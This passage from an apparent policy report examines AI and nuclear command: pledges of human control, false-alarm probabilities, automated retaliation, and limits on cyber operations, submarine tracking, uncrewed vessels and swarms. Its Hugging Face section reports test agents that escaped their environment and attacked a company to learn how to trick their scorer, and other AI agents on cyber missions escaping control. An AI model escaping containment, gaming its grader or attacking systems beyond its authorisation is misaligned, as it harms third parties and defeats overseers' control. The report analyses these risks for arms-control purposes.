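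Trump, Xi and President Putin did release a written declaration in Shenzhen on the day of the meeting. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, in which the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The promised dialogue would be an obvious place to ask Russia for the pledge that China made in 2024, but the leaders set no timetable for it.

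So far, the Shenzhen understanding is known only from one American official's description of a conversation. The 2024 statement is better evidence of a shared commitment because China published the words itself.

| | Parties | Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Assessing a warning | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Working paper, 2022** | Britain, France, United States | Covered | Covered | Covered |
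| **US declaration, final version, 2023** | 58 states by November 2024 | No nuclear clause | No nuclear clause | No nuclear clause |
| **Seoul summit, 2024** | More than 60 states, four of them nuclear powers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Biden and Xi, 2024** | United States, China | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it** | United States, China | Covered only as a "major" operation | Unclear | Unclear |

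### What "human control" could mean

None of these texts defines human control. Governments could give the phrase at least four meanings, and each leaves different tasks to software.

| Meaning | What software could still do |
|---|---|
| A human gives the order | Detect an attack, assess it, recommend a response and transmit the order |
| A human can veto a launch | Begin a launch by itself, and complete it unless somebody intervenes |
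| Humans interpret the warning | Collect and sort the sensor data, but not decide alone whether an attack is under way |
| No AI enters the chain | Nothing, from the sensors to the missiles |

If officers are asleep, confused or cut off, a nuclear launch that requires their order won't happen, but one they can only veto will go ahead. The Biden-Xi statement refers to human control over the *decision* to use nuclear weapons, and the natural reading is that a person has to decide to use them. A government could still call a veto "human control", since a person is able to stop the machine.

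The statement says much less about warnings. A government could have software assess every warning, with no officers involved, and still keep the promise because the president would see the result and decide. The 2022 and Seoul wording would make this much harder to defend, since telling the president that an attack is under way is plainly an action critical to informing the decision. Even under that wording, "involvement" might only mean that an officer watches a screen and passes on its message.

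*AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) reports that the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, already have some AI techniques in their nuclear command systems. It considers deep learning, which is behind today's leading models, a much larger challenge than these older, simpler techniques. A complete ban on AI in these systems would be the clearest rule if governments were starting afresh, but now it would require them either to remove existing software or to argue about whether it counts as AI. It would also rule out useful tools, such as a program that looks for faults in the communication links.

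Countries also differ in who can order a nuclear strike. An American president can do so alone, while some other governments reportedly require several officials to take part. Su and colleagues point out that these differences, and the secrecy around them, make it hard to say what maintaining human control would mean in practice.

### How often an alarm would be true

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures that governments use to detect nuclear attacks and order the use of nuclear weapons. It matters which part of NC3 a pledge covers, as a simple calculation shows.

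Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 275 over a year. Suppose also that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once every 27 years.

Over 10 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Of the 1,099 alarms, only 99 would be true, or about 9 per cent. In general, if *a* is the chance of an attack, *d* the chance of detecting one and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the probability that an alarm is true is:

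*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Most alarms are false because attacks are rare, just as most of the people flagged in the imaginary city were civilians. If a leader orders a nuclear response to a false alarm, a human has made the decision, so the government has kept the promise in the Biden-Xi statement.

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the system never missed an attack, only 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 days would raise that share to about 50 per cent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) expects that AI could make warning systems faster and better at characterising attacks, but a leader facing an alarm would benefit far more from fewer false alarms than from speed.

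A second source of evidence makes a larger difference. Suppose officers can also check a radar that works on different principles from the satellites that raised the alarm. The radar detects 99 per cent of real attacks and confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. If it confirms the alarm, the probability of an attack rises from 9 per cent to about 91 per cent. If it shows nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 1,000. A person who sees only the satellite system's conclusion has to decide without the radar evidence. As with the second check in the city, the gain disappears if one AI program interprets both sensors and makes the same mistake with both.

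The chance that an alarm is true also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000, and about 91 per cent of the original system's alarms would be true. But a crisis also produces more activity that software could mistake for an attack. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, only about 50 per cent of alarms would be true.

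In reality, nobody knows these numbers. No country has detected a nuclear missile attack, so engineers must train and test their software on simulations, and the daily chance of an attack is a guess. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) accepts that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that its limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

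Officers have recognized false alarms by weighing the computer's warning against other evidence. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into them. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that the United States would begin a war with so few, knew that the system was new, and had no confirmation from ground radars. He correctly reported a malfunction.

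Petrov interpreted the warning but did not have the authority to order a launch, so a pledge that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons would let a government replace an officer in his position with software.

These cases suggest that, to be useful, an officer needs evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm, and enough time and authority to disagree with that system. They do not prove that people are always better than machines at this work. Petrov admitted afterwards that he had been unsure, and another officer might have passed the alarm on as genuine.

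### Limits on the type and extent of AI

Su and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, want governments to discuss more than keeping a "human in the loop". They propose that governments work out what level of human control they need, then set red lines for both the type of AI they put into nuclear systems and how much they rely on it. They say a human in the loop isn't enough because operators may trust a system's output too much, or mistrust it when it is right. If the output concerns an incoming attack, either mistake could contribute to a nuclear response or to the loss of forces.

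A limit on type might exclude models whose conclusions operators cannot trace to the evidence. A limit on extent might allow AI to schedule maintenance or sort images, but not to alert a leader to an attack unless officers have confirmed it from the original data. These are only illustrations, but they show how such a limit could address the false alarm directly. Requiring officers to see two independent kinds of sensor data would have changed the probability in the calculation far more than requiring the president to give the order.

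The proposal also covers "related systems", such as conventional missiles that could destroy nuclear launchers. Limits on those systems would be harder to agree on because armies want such weapons for conventional wars.

The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, has made a similar proposal that separates models by risk. Governments would halt the use of the riskiest models until they had agreed on a way to assess the danger. For less risky models, officials would negotiate on keeping humans in control, while experts outside government discussed practical ways to ensure it. This is easier to accept than a complete ban because it leaves older software in place. But governments would have to agree on which models are the riskiest, and the halt could last indefinitely if they did not.

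Su and colleagues acknowledge that AI is hard to define and that a model's technical specifications are becoming a less reliable guide to what it can do. Cooperation on safety is also difficult. Countries review one another's civilian nuclear power practices and follow common standards, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what they can share about nuclear weapons, and each government would probably have to check its data internally.

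Red lines would therefore begin largely as national rules that governments announced to one another. Rivals could not easily tell whether a government was following them, but it would still have a reason to obey limits on its own warning software, because a false alarm could lead to the country's destruction. By contrast, a government would be tempted to break a promise not to track a rival's launchers.

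### Whether the pledge costs anything

Critics can object that the pledge on nuclear weapons has not reduced the danger because no state wants a machine to launch them, with or without a pledge. Leaders value their control over these weapons, and few would hand it to software that could start a war by mistake. NTI makes the related point that it is hard to explain why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed, especially when the weapons exist mainly to deter.

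The objection is largely right about the present, at least for a first strike. The Biden-Xi statement probably did not make either country change a system or cancel a programme. It is also poor evidence that they would agree to limits that required them to give something up.

A pledge sets a baseline. Officials who oppose a risky project can cite the pledge against colleagues who support the project, and diplomats can ask how it applies to early warning or communications. It also helps to seek a pledge early, because a government that came to fear a sudden attack on its leaders might want an automated system and would then be much less willing to sign.

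In 2019 the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States should develop an automated nuclear response system, because new missiles were shortening the time a president would have to react. Their proposal was not government policy. They wanted to make deterrence more reliable, so support for automation need not come from indifference to nuclear war.

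Governments have also treated the wording as if it mattered. The United States dropped the nuclear clause in 2023 because American allies had doubts about it, and China accepted the Lima sentence but not the Seoul document. These choices suggest that the promise is not completely empty, although governments sometimes resist harmless words for diplomatic reasons.

The pledge against automated launch is a useful baseline only if governments build on it. It could even do harm if leaders cited it as proof that they had dealt with AI in nuclear forces while they automated the assessment of warnings. The pledge is worth keeping because it requires so little of governments, but for the same reason it deserves little credit for reducing strategic risk so far. A promise about who interprets warnings would require more, including trained staff and separate sensors, but it would address a more likely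 mistake.

### Automated retaliation

The claim that no state wants automated launch is weakest when applied to retaliation. During the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order a response, so they built Perimeter, a system often known in the West as the "Dead Hand". It entered service in 1985.

According to most accounts, leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system could not reach the high command, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could launch rockets that flew over the country and transmitted firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without the crew, but the leadership did not adopt it. Russian officers have since said that Perimeter remains in service, though outsiders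 know little about its present form.

The argument for such a system is that a president who knows retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In the false-alarm calculation, waiting would prevent a mistake 91 per cent of the time. Automation could also make the threat of retaliation more credible, as experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest. A country with few launchers and vulnerable communications would benefit most, and AI that threatened those launchers or communications would make the system more attractive.

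The argument against automatic retaliation is that a fault could start the war the system was meant to deter. A machine that retaliated after every alarm from the imaginary warning system would have about a two-in-three chance of launching by mistake within 30 years. Requiring evidence of actual explosions would greatly reduce the danger. If that cut false triggers to one per million days, the chance over 30 years would be about 1 per cent, still very high for a mistake that could destroy several countries. If leaders switched the system on only for a 30-day crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch during the crisis would be about 0.003 per cent, provided the crisis did not make faults more likely.

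Perimeter satisfies most versions of the pledge if its crew makes the final choice. Without the crew, whether it complies depends on the pledge's wording. A government could argue that its president exercised "human control over the decision" by switching the system on, much as a ship's captain switches on an automatic anti-missile gun. But the president would have decided before knowing whether an attack would come, who would launch it or how large it would be, and there might be nobody left to change the decision.

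The 2022 wording would probably forbid the version without a crew, because no human would help execute the order. The Biden-Xi statement is more ambiguous, but the United States and China could clarify it by agreeing that a living person must authorise each nuclear launch after the event that prompts it. A bunker crew could still retaliate after its government had been killed, so a country afraid of a surprise attack could keep its deterrent.

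## Possible limits on cyber operations, tracking of nuclear forces and uncrewed vehicles

Even if only a president can order a nuclear launch, a rival could still hack the warning networks or hunt the submarines that the president relies on. Pledges of human control do not address either danger. Rival powers could also agree to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks, limit the tracking of nuclear forces, follow rules when uncrewed ships and aircraft meet, or keep swarms of armed drones away from nuclear bases.

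### Cyber operations against nuclear command

A ban on cyber operations against nuclear command would forbid governments from entering one another's command and early-warning networks, even just to copy data. It has to cover spying because the victim cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack. The ban could also keep out autonomous agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out a long series of actions by themselves. This would apply to a country's own agents as well as its rival's.

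Hacking used to require scarce experts, but AI agents can now supply much of the skill, which makes the ban more urgent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) explains that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects, partly because attackers struggled to assemble enough skilled people and to predict what their operations would do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this by letting models attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest network so far, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. In April, the first model to complete any of these tests had beaten only a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew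 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to defeat it.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nuclear command networks also differ from a company's. Many have no connection to the internet, and some run on old, specialised equipment. Until 2019, one American system for sending nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks. But isolated networks can still be attacked, as Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, showed by damaging Iranian centrifuges on a network with no internet link.

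AISI's results therefore do not show that an AI model could break into a nuclear command network. They raise more concern about the contractors, suppliers and telephone companies that nuclear forces depend on, since their networks look much more like the simulated one. At $168 an attempt, many more governments and private groups could try to break into these networks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

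An AI agent could also enter a sensitive network without orders. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on hacking problems, some possibly unsolvable. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through a file-sharing system, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

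Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous system had carried out the whole intrusion, and that the company did not know which model was behind it and had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 20 July, a week after the attack had peaked, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. According to a Reuters account in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), the FBI knew about the hacking before OpenAI did.

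If the agents had entered another country's early-warning network during a crisis, officers there would have found a large, coordinated intrusion of the kind they might expect just before a missile attack. If their leaders had asked the American government about it over a hotline, the Americans would probably have denied any involvement. The denial would have been sincere but wrong, because the company that ran the agents did not yet know what they had done.

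Agents that work for a government could cause the same confusion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* warns that a model ordered to break into one network might unexpectedly attack a third party, such as the target's cloud provider. That provider might also serve a nuclear force. Just Security has published a similar warning that agents on government cyber missions could escape control and cause escalation. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that responsibility becomes much harder to trace when a few people run very large numbers of agents.

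Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes a hypothetical path to war. A private group uses an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid, a few influential critics of China use circumstantial evidence to blame it for the attack, and the president retaliates. The quick retaliation is the least plausible step, because governments have usually responded slowly to cyberattacks. The United States took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017. But leaders would feel much less able to wait if they thought someone was blinding their nuclear warning system.

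An agreement not to attack would need to make each government responsible for agents that run on its territory, including those of private companies. A promise alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since nobody at OpenAI intended it. The agreement could also require developers to keep records of what their agents do and to report an escape within hours, perhaps through the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

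### What a cyber ban would cost

The country with the best hackers would give up the most under such an agreement. The United States has explored ways to stop hostile missiles by cyber means before launch, and it would not want to lose this ability against North Korea. An agreement limited to the United States, China and Russia would preserve that option. All three would still lose intelligence about each other's nuclear procedures, and some of that intelligence may be reassuring. But a country that kept the agreement could defend its networks as strongly as before, so it would lose fairly little if its rival cheated.

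Current US policy, however, favors using AI in cyber operations. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, quoted in Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, the White House promises to use agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption". That does not rule out an exception for nuclear command, but the officials who run these operations would have to accept one.

Keeping a country's own agents out of its nuclear networks would also have a drawback, because AI can help defend networks. Hugging Face used it to detect the intrusion, then to reconstruct it within hours instead of days from more than 17,000 recorded events. A sensible rule would allow software that only reads records and alerts an officer, but forbid agents that can change settings or send commands. This would keep most of the benefit while preventing a faulty agent from shutting down a warning system by itself.

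The ban would be hard to define because many satellites and radio links carry both nuclear and conventional messages. If it protected all of them, an army could shield its conventional communications by sending a few nuclear messages over the same links. Governments could instead exchange lists of protected systems. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. But unlike the locations of reactors, which are usually known already, a list of command networks would help a hacker who meant to break the agreement.

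A government that wanted to cheat could hire criminals or enter through a supplier that was not on the list. Since July 2026 it could also claim that an AI agent had escaped from a test. Governments should therefore agree in advance that an accident is still a breach, and that the country responsible must stop the intrusion and hand over its records. An honest government could do this fairly easily, but one that had planned the attack would have to forge the records or refuse.

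Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested in 2014 that the major nuclear powers agree not to hack one another's nuclear command systems. In *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021), Perkovich, Levite and colleagues brought together American and Chinese experts to give the two governments a shared, unclassified basis for discussing cyber threats to these systems. More recently, Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon have called for new international norms on autonomous cyber agents, according to *In Foreign Affairs*, a notice from IAPS, the research institute where they work. Their proposal concerns such agents in general, not only those that might enter nuclear networks.

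### Tracking missile submarines and mobile launchers

A limit on tracking nuclear forces may be the most valuable of these, because the fear of losing those forces gives both sides a reason to strike first. Horowitz describes how AI could add to this fear. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously, while software combined their images with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing missile submarines. The US Navy's research office has sought to build ocean datasets and train software to track better than people do.

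Governments could limit tracking by place or by quantity. A keep-out zone would close an area of sea to the other side's submarine-hunting vessels and sensors, and a cap would limit how many of them each side could own. A standard formula from the theory of search gives a rough idea of what each would achieve. If vessels search at random and together sweep an area *S* each day, the chance of detecting a submarine somewhere in an area *A* within *t* days is:

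1 − e^(−*St*/*A*)

Suppose each uncrewed vessel detects submarines within a strip 10 kilometres wide and travels at 10 kilometres an hour. Each vessel then sweeps 2,400 square kilometres a day, so 100 vessels sweep 240,000. In a patrol area of a million square kilometres, they have a 21 per cent chance of detecting a given submarine in one day and a 51 per cent chance in three. If a treaty capped the fleet at 20 vessels, the one-day chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

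A keep-out zone would also give the submarine's owner time to notice an intruder. If the million square kilometres formed a square, a vessel would need about 50 hours to travel from the boundary to the centre. But a zone could also make submarines easier to find by narrowing the area to search. If the fleet of 100 broke the agreement and entered a zone of only 100,000 square kilometres, it would have a 91 per cent chance of finding a given submarine on the first day. Zones would therefore have to be large, and submarines would have to remain free to leave them.

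Real searches are not random, detection ranges vary greatly with water conditions, and a navy may lose a submarine after detecting it. Still, the calculation shows why the number of searching vessels matters. A navy may be able to afford to send out hundreds of small uncrewed vessels, even though hundreds of crewed ships would be too expensive.

The main obstacle to limiting the tracking of nuclear forces is that ordinary defence needs the same sensors. A microphone on the seabed picks up any passing submarine, including one sent to sink merchant ships. NATO would need to detect Russian attack submarines in the North Atlantic to protect convoys coming from America, so it could hardly remove its sensors from the waters around Iceland. The problem is just as bad on land. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and with a conventional one it threatens American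 ships and Guam. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would search for DF-26 launchers to protect themselves, and Chinese commanders would see this as a hunt for part of their nuclear force.

Russia and China would gain most today from limits on tracking nuclear forces. Both keep missiles on trucks, and China's submarines have to pass through straits that American allies can watch. The United States would give up an advantage in hunting submarines. But it also keeps a large part of its nuclear arsenal at sea, and Britain keeps all of its arsenal there. If AI and cheap sensors made submarines easier to find, the United States and Britain would have reason to want the limits, but by then China might have an advantage to protect.

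Limits on tracking nuclear forces would be easy to evade. A navy could call its sensors oceanographic instruments, and often they would be useful for oceanography too. An army could buy satellite pictures from a company in a third country and analyse them indoors. Even proving a breach could be dangerous, because a navy that complained about a drone following its submarine would have to reveal where the submarine had been. Scharre and Lamberth observe that openness which calms a rival may also expose a military's weaknesses.

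In a 1987 speech at Murmansk, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suggested limiting rivalry in anti-submarine weapons in northern waters. The United States generally refused to negotiate about its navy because it depended on sea power more than the Soviet Union did. That reasoning still applies, so caps on sensors seem out of reach for now. Rival navies might accept a smaller measure, such as keeping uncrewed vessels out of the waters just outside each other's missile submarine ports in peacetime. Submarines are easiest to detect and follow there, and the country that owns them can patrol those waters without revealing secrets.

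### Encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft

Rules for encounters have a much better record. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed one another, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to stay well clear of each other. Crews were not to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. Crews also had to signal their manoeuvres and warn of submarines exercising nearby. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons.

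CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposes a similar "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed ships and aircraft, to address the risk that a machine's mistake looks like a deliberate attack. Horowitz, a co-author, has since repeated the proposal. The idea has had some support in China. In February 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese army called for confidence-building measures with the United States that included military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Stokes and Daniel Remler urge the two governments to discuss what should happen when one country's drone ship collides with another's.

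The 1972 rules would need some changes. Captains use their judgement to decide what "well clear" means, but programmers need a number, such as 500 metres for a slow vessel and more for a fast one. A rival who knew the number could force an uncrewed ship off course by sailing at the edge of the limit so that the software turned the ship away. The agreement would therefore also have to forbid deliberate obstruction.

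CNAS suggests that paint, lights or radio signals could mark a vehicle's degree of autonomy, but acknowledges that nothing forces a navy to mark its vehicles truthfully. Levels of autonomy are also hard to define, and operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems. A simpler mark would show only that nobody is on board and which country owns the vehicle. But a rival might be more willing to shoot at a vessel if it knew that nobody would die.

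Each uncrewed vessel would also need an operator who answered radio calls on an agreed frequency, because captains expect an answer when they call a crewed ship. Jamming or distance may break the operator's link to the vessel, and then nobody can recall it. The rules could require a vessel that has lost contact to slow down, move away from foreign ships and keep its weapons inactive.

CNAS considers a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous system fires only if it has been fired at. If every country adopted this posture, none of their machines should start a fight. But a machine might mistake a flare or warning shots for an attack and fire back. A stricter rule would forbid uncrewed vessels to fire in peacetime unless a human decides to. Navies would lose some vessels as a result, and a rival might be tempted to seize them, as China seized an American underwater drone in 2016. That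 loss seems acceptable, since a country can replace a drone and demand compensation.

The agreement should also settle who is responsible for what a machine does. The simplest rule is to hold the owning state responsible, as if an officer on board had ordered the action, so that no government can excuse an attack by blaming its software. Similarly, under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid 3 million Canadian dollars. Such liability would let a government admit responsibility for an accident without admitting hostile intent, though it would not prevent the accident.

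Both sides would gain from these rules and give up little. A country that uses harassment to press its claims at sea would lose the most. It could evade the rules by having its coast guard or fishing boats do the harassing, so an agreement that covered only navies would be weak. CNAS also suggests closing some areas to autonomous systems, but admits that governments might see this as a concession on their territorial claims. The areas where clashes are most likely are often disputed.

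Past experience also suggests that such rules would have modest results. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there. The United States and China signed agreements on maritime safety in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters between them have continued. Such rules work best against accidents and work badly when one side wants a confrontation, although even then they make that side's conduct easier to recognise.

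An accident would be far worse if the vessel carried a nuclear weapon, so CNAS also raises the possibility of banning nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and aircraft. The United States would give up only an option it has so far declined, having chosen to put a crew on its new B-21 bomber. Russia is the difficult case because it would have to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that President Putin announced in 2018.

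### Swarms and autonomous attack near nuclear forces

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements. Large armed swarms could threaten nuclear forces because drones are cheap enough to use against many launchers, bombers or radars at once. If one side kept swarms close to the other's bases, both sides would enter a crisis knowing that an attack could come within minutes. Governments could limit the size of swarms or ban armed autonomous vehicles within a set distance of nuclear bases.

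Ukraine has already attacked nuclear-capable aircraft with drones. On 1 June 2025 its security service launched 117 drones from lorries deep inside Russia to attack air bases that housed long-range bombers. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. Operators flew the drones remotely, and Ukrainian officials said software could take over if a drone lost its signal.

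Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is good evidence that an attack on part of a nuclear force need not lead to nuclear war. But the circumstances were favourable, because Russia still had its submarines, silos and mobile launchers, it knew who had attacked, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. A similar attack by the United States or China could look like the start of an attempt to disarm Russia completely.

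The lorries also show a weakness in any distance limit. Drones launched from a few kilometres away break the limit only when they attack, and by then it is too late to protest. A limit would work better against forces that a rival stations openly, such as armed uncrewed vessels waiting outside a submarine port. These are also the forces a government is most likely to use to apply pressure in a crisis, and withdrawing them would be a visible way to calm it.

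A cap on swarm size would be much easier to evade than a distance limit. If the cap were 100 vehicles, an army could build ten swarms of 100 and connect them with a software update. It could also claim that people were steering the drones. A distance limit avoids both problems if it covers every armed uncrewed vehicle, regardless of how many there are and whether people or software control them.

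Even a distance limit could protect only places both sides know about, such as missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports and the garrisons of mobile launchers. Nobody can draw a protected circle around a hidden launcher or a submarine at sea without revealing its position. Some bases also house conventional forces. China's missile submarines share a base on Hainan island with other warships, and American commanders would not want to promise to spare it in a war over Taiwan.

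For that reason, a peacetime limit would be much easier to agree on than one that continued in wartime. The United States has invested in large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons partly to offset the size of China's forces, but it does not need to station them near Chinese nuclear bases before a war. A limit that ended when fighting began would help in a crisis but would lapse during a conventional war, when the danger to nuclear forces might be greatest. Each side could still tell its commanders to leave the other's nuclear bases alone as long as the other side did the same.

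Lamberth and Scharre suggested that states could ban swarms of small armed drones, and the analyst Zachary Kallenborn has argued that governments should treat large armed autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. The CNAS idea of closing some areas to autonomous systems could apply to nuclear bases, although its examples are demilitarised zones, airline routes and disputed waters. It may help to act soon, before armies depend on large coordinated swarms as they already depend on drones.

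### How the four limits compare

In the ratings below, strategic value means how much a limit would reduce the danger of war between nuclear powers if both sides kept it. The ratings are judgements, and new technology could change them. For instance, a breakthrough in finding submarines would make limits on tracking more valuable and probably harder to negotiate.

| Limit | Strategic value | Clarity of definition | Ease of checking |
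|---|---|---|---|
| **No cyber operations against nuclear command; no autonomous agents there** | High. Leaders would have less reason to fear that a rival had blinded them or cut off their orders. | Medium. "Do not enter" is a simple rule, but many networks carry both nuclear and conventional messages. | Low. A victim may never find the intruder, or may find it and blame the wrong country. |
| **Limits on tracking submarines and mobile launchers** | Very high. A country that trusts its forces to survive has little reason to fire early. | Low for sensors and software, which also serve ordinary defence. Medium for a zone with a boundary on a map. | Low. Analysts work indoors, and a complaint could reveal where a submarine had been. |
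| **Rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft** | Low to medium. Single incidents have seldom led to war, but several in a crisis might. | High. Distances, signals and the firing of a weapon are physical facts. | High. Nearby crews can watch and record what a vessel does. |
| **No armed uncrewed vehicles near nuclear bases; limits on swarms** | Medium. Known bases would be safer from sudden attack, but submarines at sea and dispersed launchers would gain nothing. | High for a distance from a known base. Low for a "swarm", which an army can split up or join together. | Medium. Guards and radar can detect vehicles stationed nearby, but not drones hidden in lorries. |

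## Checking compliance with limits on software

Verification is how a party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Inspectors under the missile treaties could count or measure launchers. But limits on military AI often concern the program a machine runs, which a rival cannot see from outside.

### How inspectors told two Soviet missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty raised a similar problem. It banned the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads, but not the SS-25, which had one warhead and too long a range for the treaty to cover. The Soviet Union wanted to put SS-25s at former SS-20 bases. The SS-25s travelled in sealed canisters, and American negotiators feared that a canister might hide an SS-20.

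The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989 American inspectors visited a base for each kind of missile and took benchmark measurements, which their Soviet escorts confirmed. At later inspections they measured the outside of each canister. A missile passed if the reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark; otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

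This worked because warheads are physical objects, and nobody can change their number by editing software. A reading from outside the canister also revealed little about how the warheads were built.

Inspectors aboard an uncrewed ship would have nothing comparable to measure. Fujimoto and Benz point out that research on the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. The physicist Jürgen Altmann writes in Lawfare that armed forces would consider an inspection of a weapon's control software much too intrusive, and could change the software soon afterwards anyway.

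Data centres are no easier to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can tell fuel for power stations from material for bombs by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and prohibited computations leave no comparable traces.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Showing software to a rival also exposes the software's weaknesses. If inspectors learned how a ship's program recognises a threat, their own navy could work out how to fool it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. An agreement needs enough transparency for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

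Suppose a government will sign only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a breach within a year, but inspections that gave it even a 40 per cent chance would expose its rival's bases to attack. No level of inspection satisfies both sides, so they keep arming, although both would save money by stopping. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would not have to be perfect.

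Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes were continuing. They had almost no direct evidence, but they expected Iraq to be good at hiding it. The United States invaded the next year. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which other countries could monitor by spying.

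Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar importance, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian. A ban on tracking launchers would be especially hard to verify. To prove that it had stopped, the United States would have to show Russian or Chinese inspectors what its satellites could see and what its software could recognise, and the inspectors would learn how to hide launchers better.

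*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that improved monitoring technology does not necessarily help, because it can also improve spying. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this to AI. A government will hand over less data if it fears what a rival's AI could infer from that data. The rival then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the government's fear. Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept, but he calls it conjecture that they would work against a determined state.

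### Hardware and behaviour that others can see

The trade-off is mildest when a country can check a limit without entering its rival's bases. Existing satellites, radars and ships' cameras can detect an armed uncrewed vessel waiting outside a submarine port, or record which vessel fired first.

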